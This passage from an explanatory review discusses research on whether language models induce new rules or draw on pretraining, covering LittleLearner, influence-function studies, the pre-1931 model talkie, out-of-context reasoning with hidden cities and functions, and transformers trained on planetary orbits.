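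The second was to train the model further, by fine-tuning it on elementary material and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This helped with elementary problems but only slightly with advanced ones, even when the reinforcement learning included advanced problems. The same training improved the unfiltered model's scores on advanced problems far more.

The third, putting three solved problems in the prompt before each question, comes closest to a test of rule induction.

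| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems | Advanced problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions in ordinary sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers without solutions | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The model copied the style of the examples, giving short answers after short examples, but did not learn new mathematics from them. Written explanations of the method made no difference. On the project's website, Li and colleagues call the overall result "elicitation, not acquisition", because each method brought out what the model had already learned without adding much to it.

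The evidence on examples is weaker than the evidence on further training. Even the best examples raised the elementary score by less than three points, so this model may be poor at learning from any prompt. The examples' relevance is also uncertain. The paper's main text describes three examples for every type of problem, but the appendix mentions hand-written solutions only for 43 elementary-school topics. If the advanced questions came with elementary examples, the prompt did not demonstrate the rules the model needed.

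The boundary is not entirely sharp. Given 1,024 attempts at each Grade 8 problem, LittleLearner solved less than half as many problems as the unfiltered model according to the main text, but about two-thirds as many according to the appendix. Grade level is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a model. LittleLearner was better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn one-digit division first.

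### Does this apply to frontier models?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that in-context learning may be weaker in a model of this size than in the largest ones. The olympiad results suggest the difference is large. Claude Opus 4.8 worked out most of the verb forms of Komnzo from 14 sentences, and no plausible amount of prior reading about the language would explain that.

The tasks a model has trained on may matter as much as its size. Raventós and colleagues' network learned to handle new tasks only after training on thousands of different ones. Filtering LittleLearner's training text for elementary-school content probably removed most of the material in which someone infers an unfamiliar rule from data, such as puzzles with solutions, statistics and computer code. Frontier models have trained on all of these, in many languages and subjects. If such material teaches a general method of inferring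 rules, we can conclude little from LittleLearner's failure about models trained on it.

The result on further training may generalize better. It supports the view that reinforcement learning mainly draws on what a model gained in pretraining. But the researchers tested modest amounts of reinforcement learning, starting from a model that solved about one advanced problem in 17. Companies train far stronger models for much longer. LittleLearner does not show whether that would eventually create new abilities. The experiment would be hard to repeat with frontier models because they are trained on most of what people have written, and that data has no comparable boundary.

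### Tracing an answer back to its sources

With an ordinary model, researchers can work backwards from an answer to the training data. The simplest method is to search the training text for the answer, as Zimmerman and colleagues did for their invented languages. This requires access to the text, and a search for exact words misses paraphrases and translations. Finding the answer in the text also does not prove that the model used it.

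Influence functions address this last problem. They estimate how much a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the model for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers calculate an approximation:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

∇L, the gradient of the document's loss, measures how each weight affects the model's prediction of the document. ∇f measures how each weight affects the log-probability of the answer. H measures how sharply the loss on all the training data rises when the weights move away from their trained values, so H⁻¹ shrinks the changes that would raise that loss most sharply.

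In a model with a single weight, if ∇L is −2, raising the weight makes the document easier to predict. If ∇f is 3, raising it also makes the answer more likely. With an H of 4, the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so training on the document makes the answer more likely. With an H of 40, the influence is only 0.15.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The factual questions included how high the tallest mountain is, and the mathematical ones involved two-step sums, the slope of a line between two points, or simple equations.

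The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained the answer in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer in those documents only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one. A search of the collection found documents with answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 sums, but these documents ranked below the top 500.

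For mathematics questions, the influential documents more often showed how to solve that kind of problem. For every slope question asked of the larger model, the 100 most influential documents included at least one that gave the method as a formula or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to others, although the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly showed no such pattern, and neither did control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

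Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by applying procedures learned from many documents, not by retrieving answers. They could examine only a sample of the pretraining data, so the documents that mattered most may have been outside it. They consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, and the consistent pattern across questions supports their view. They also left out the fine-tuning data, and influence functions for models of this size rely on several rough approximations.

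The researchers point out that their study did not test inductive reasoning. A model that applies a known formula for slopes has recalled the rule, even if it has not recalled the answer. In a language puzzle, the equivalent of the formula would be a method such as comparing two sentences that differ in one word. A model could have learned that method from published puzzle solutions and still have to infer the rules of Mixe from the examples. An influence study of olympiad puzzles could check whether the most influential documents are about the language or about solving puzzles. This distinction might also help explain LittleLearner's results, since the filter removed documents that teach advanced procedures along with those that contain the answers.

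### Training only on the past

Some researchers limit a model's knowledge by date instead of by difficulty. A model trained only on old text cannot recall anything discovered later. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. The researchers also trained a second model with the same design on recent web pages, using the same amount of computation.

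One of their tests was programming, which did not exist in 1930. They gave models of several sizes a few random Python functions as examples, then asked them to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts but improved slowly with size. All the correct programs from the old-text models were single lines or small changes to an example.

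In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might also be a lucky edit, since the model had 100 attempts and copying the encoding function produced most of the answer. Counting how often the model made this change, compared with other one-character changes, would help distinguish the two explanations.

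It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. Old books can have modern introductions, and some files carry the wrong date. An early version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws, and the 13-billion-weight version had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern software for reading scanned pages can insert recent facts into the text, while older software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. The researchers also used recent Claude models to train the chat version, which may have given it some modern traits.

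Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a much more ambitious test of this kind. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported in February 2026 that he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard a system that succeeded as having artificial general intelligence.

The test would require the hardest kind of rule induction, with few clues and no one to select them. But there were clues by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. The experimenters would have to decide how much the prompt should reveal. Asking the model to explain Mercury's orbit with curved space would give away the main idea, while asking for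 a better theory of gravity would give away much less. A single page from a later textbook in the training data could also invalidate a success, and talkie shows how easily such pages get in.

A failure might mean only that the model had too little training data. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text up to 1930, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A 1911 cut-off would leave less text.

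## Rules that must be pieced together from training examples

A system that derived general relativity from the physics of 1911 would have to combine clues from many texts, none of which states the theory. Two groups have tested much smaller versions of this task, with opposite results. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities, which could often identify the unnamed city. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the orbits of planets, which did not infer Newton's law of gravitation.

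### A city with a number for a name

Treutlein and colleagues asked whether a model could work out a dangerous fact that its developers had removed from the training data, using hints left in the rest of the data. They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. The model infers a hidden fact from many training examples and uses it later without any of them in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also counts a model's ability to describe a habit it acquired in fine-tuning as this kind of reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the wider term "out-of-context reasoning" for reaching any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the model's context.

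The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short questions and answers covering five places, which were given names such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. City 50337 was Paris, but London is almost equally far from Sydney, so it fits this example too. The distance to one known place narrows the location to a circle on the globe, and the distances to two usually narrow it to two points. Other examples gave only compass directions.

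Each distance included a random error of up to 200 km, so the model could not match it to a figure it had memorised. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the unknown one.

The test questions contained no distances. When asked to name the city, the model was right 56% of the time on average, over ten training runs with different code numbers. It also chose a typical local food over four options from nearby countries 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. To check for a general bias toward answering "Paris", the researchers measured how often the model gave that answer for the other codes, and it did so much less often.

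The prompts in both training and testing included one hint, that the numbers were codes for cities around the world, so the model only had to work out which city it was.

### Functions, coins and odd sums

The other four tasks hid different kinds of information:

| Task | One training example | What the model had to infer | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | One input and its output, such as 19 and 6 | The function, here division by 3, rounded down | Correct code for most of the simple functions |
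| Coins | One toss | Whether a coin's bias is 0.7 or 0.8 | Low accuracy, but above guessing |
| Parity | Whether a sum of four to six hidden values is odd | Which of eight variables are 0 and which are 1 | 80% probability on the correct value |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced the data | Poor, but above the baseline |

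The pair 19 and 6 also fits "subtract 13", so a single example is not enough to identify the function. Although the models were trained only to go from inputs to outputs, they could write a function's definition in Python and find an input that would produce a given output. They also managed unusual functions such as x + 883, which makes it less likely that they relied on familiar examples.

The results were erratic, however. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of learning x + 5. It often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, so it had learned that the function adds a constant, but not which one.

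In the coin task, a single head is only 8/7 times as likely from a coin with a bias of 0.8 as from one with a bias of 0.7, so telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 tosses. Every model preferred the answer 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell from the strength of this preference which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The weights evidently contained information about the coin's bias even when the model's answer was wrong.

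In the parity task, a single training example can reveal a variable's value. The same variable can occur more than once in a sum, and two copies of it always add up to an even number, so the parity of A + A + B + B + C depends only on C. About 6% of the training examples should reveal a value in this way, if the model cancels the pairs.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. To save money, the researchers didn't train GPT-4 on the functions task.

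### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

A fine-tuned model might only store the examples and work out the city when asked. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked the same questions, without letting it write out any steps. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. On the two function tasks, it beat the baseline but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. If the model cannot find the answer with the examples in its prompt, it is unlikely to find it by recalling them, so the fine-tuned models probably made the inference during training.

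The comparison is weak evidence about which method is better in general. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers chose tasks to demonstrate what fine-tuning can do. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 200 hardly helped, but a model that could reason in writing might have treated the distances as a geometry problem.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found the opposite on average, with models generalising better from the prompt than from fine-tuning. Its main experiments used nonsense words and implausible operations. Fine-tuning may do relatively well when the hidden answer is something the model already knows about, such as Paris, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

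### A new name for an old concept

A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *Connecting the Dots* finds the results unsurprising because the model must already represent the concept somewhere and fine-tuning will eventually adjust the weights until the new name activates it. The reader also doubts that this should be called "reasoning".

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence for a similar explanation in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights. They repeated the city and function tasks but fine-tuned only one layer at a time. They then recorded what the fine-tuning added to the model's internal numbers at 40 positions in two unrelated passages. Almost all the additions pointed along the same line. In effect, the fine-tuned layer was adding one fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector.

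Wang and colleagues also trained such vectors directly and added them only where the code name occurred. These vectors worked at least as well as fine-tuning. For a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, the words closest to the vector from fine-tuning included "cautious" and "lowering". The researchers suggest that the vector steers the model towards a concept it already has, which it can use in many other tasks.

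Some of their results complicate this account. Vectors from different training runs for the same function were quite different from each other and from the vector that would turn the code name's representation into that of the real function. The effect also depended on which layer they fine-tuned. The best layer was the second for the function 3x + 2 and the fifteenth for Tokyo, and fine-tuning all the layers at once gave almost no success on either task.

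Even if the explanation is right, training still had to pick out the one city that fits thousands of distances. This resembles Bayesian inference with a prior from pretraining, and the prior sometimes outweighs the evidence. When the unknown city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after Treutlein and colleagues added distances to nearby Turkish cities. The distances were probably precise enough, because the model could tell London from Paris, which are about as far apart as Ankara and Istanbul (350 km). Istanbul is the more famous city, and the researchers used famous cities in the main experiment to avoid this problem.

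### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues took their question from the history of astronomy. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. A model that predicts orbits might have learned something like Kepler's rule, something like Newton's law, or neither.

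Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Its input was only the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, and it was trained to predict the next ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

To find out whether the model had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed an "inductive bias probe". It tests which rules a model prefers when it has only a few examples of a new quantity. A model that had learned mechanics should prefer rules based on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which together make up the system's state. The probe has five steps:

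1. The researchers invent 100 quantities, each a simple linear function of the state.
2. For each quantity, they fine-tune a separate copy of the orbit model on 100 examples.
3. Every copy predicts its own quantity for the same set of new inputs.
4. For each pair of inputs, the researchers calculate how similar the copies' predictions are.
5. They compare these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

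In the orbit experiment, the similarity of inputs i and j is

I(i, j) = −average of (m(i) − m(j))²

where m(i) is one copy's prediction for input i, and the average is over all the copies. Suppose three copies predict 1, 4 and 2 for one input and 1.1, 3.9 and 2.1 for another. The similarity is −0.01, so the copies treat the two inputs as practically the same. If the second set of predictions were 3, 1 and 5, it would be about −7.3.

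The orbit model does not appear to rely on the state, because its predictions were not similar for the same pairs as the oracle's. It often made similar predictions for very different states, and its predictions often differed when the states were very similar.

### Five laws of gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict forces directly. They first used the planets of our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. For each of five samples of its predictions, which the paper calls galaxies, a program searched for a matching formula using addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance, and each formula leaves out a constant factor.

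| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The same search found Newton's law all five times when it was run on the oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample.

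The five formulas show that the model's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they do not show that the model had learned five other laws. All five come from the same fine-tuned model, and three do not contain the distance. The values of those three always lie between 0.54 and 1, while the planets' masses alone can make the true force vary by a factor of 10,000. A search may well return formulas like these when there is no simple pattern to find.

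The oracle also had an unfair advantage because it received the masses. In the main simulations, planets do not pull on each other, and their pull on the sun is negligible. A heavy planet and a light one therefore follow practically the same orbit, although the force on the heavy one is greater. No model could infer the difference in force from the orbit alone. The researchers partly compensated for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data.

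But the masses cannot explain all of the failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the ratio of the masses can be inferred from the motion. The search then gave m₁/e^r, which is wrong but correctly decreases with distance.

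### How much does the probe measure?

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. More than 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal moves, but the probe showed little sign that the networks relied on the full position of the pieces when learning new tasks. They tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

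Other results in the paper make these probe scores hard to interpret. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on Othello games identified which colour had more pieces with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer not trained on games. Yet the one not trained on games scored slightly higher on one of the probe's two measures for Othello and much higher on the other.

The paper reports that networks with better probe scores learn such tasks better, but it gives the correlations without their signs. Its published scores imply that the correlations between probe score and accuracy are negative, ranging from about −0.48 to −0.96 over three tasks, largely because one untrained network had an excellent probe score and poor accuracy. The failure to predict forces is therefore better evidence about the orbit model than the probe is.

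The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* raises another objection, to calling a transformer of this kind a "foundation model", which usually means a large model with many uses. Vafa also limits the claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, explaining that the study examined whether models had progressed from predictions to world models so far, not whether they could.

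### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure. The orbit model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. Before training, the model's representations of neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those of distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. The best linear estimate of a position from the model's representation had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. A model can hardly calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate positions.

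The researchers therefore trained new transformers on simpler orbits, using ordinary numbers for the coordinates. They added noise to the inputs during training, which kept small errors from accumulating over long predictions. They also varied how many past positions the model could use and checked how well they could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from its internal numbers.

| Positions available | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
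|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method, because over a short time step

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

Suppose a planet is on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration at that distance is also 1, and the time step is 0.2. The planet is now at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. Its acceleration is (−1, 0), towards the sun, so the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) for the next position, which is correct to three decimal places.

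With 100 positions, the model can instead fit an ellipse and continue it, and this gave more accurate predictions. Both methods fit the same orbits, so the model could not learn from the data that Newton's was the right one. Kepler's ellipses were better by the only standard used in training. A model that learns ellipses from such data has still found a rule, even if it is not the one physicists value more.

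The Newtonian result also depended a good deal on the researchers, who chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. The strength of the sun's pull was the same in every orbit, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Liu and colleagues looked for the force only inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had asked whether a model would use it in a new task.

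### Finding a concept and forming one

The results of the two main experiments are compatible. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, so fine-tuning only had to connect City 50337 to that knowledge. The orbit model was trained only on coordinates, so it would have had to form the concept of force from them.

A small test by Vafa and colleagues falls between the two. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 points on a planet's path, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the strength at the others. The prompt called these values "outcomes" and did not mention force. In one example, the outcome was 0.00002908 at the point (−26.06, −7.01). The squared distance from the sun is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728, and multiplying it by the outcome gives 0.0212. The next known point gives the same product, so the outcome must be 0.0212 divided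 by the squared distance. At the last point, (−20.28, −15.66), it should be about 0.0000323.

Most of the models' predictions were poor, although the training data for all three certainly covered Newton's law. Having the concept was not enough for them to recognise when it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, though. It also required 450 numbers in a single answer, so some errors may have come from writing out the results. Later models might do much better.

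Neither experiment shows a model forming a new concept from scattered evidence and then using it. Learning the function x + 883 comes closest. GPT-3.5 probably had no ready-made concept of adding 883, but it had already learned addition and numbers, and fine-tuning led it to combine them correctly. Newton's law also combines simpler concepts, such as mass, distance and squaring, but the orbit model started without these concepts, just as LittleLearner had little advanced mathematics to draw on. The orbit model's failure therefore leaves open whether a model with broader training could combine them into a law it had never read.
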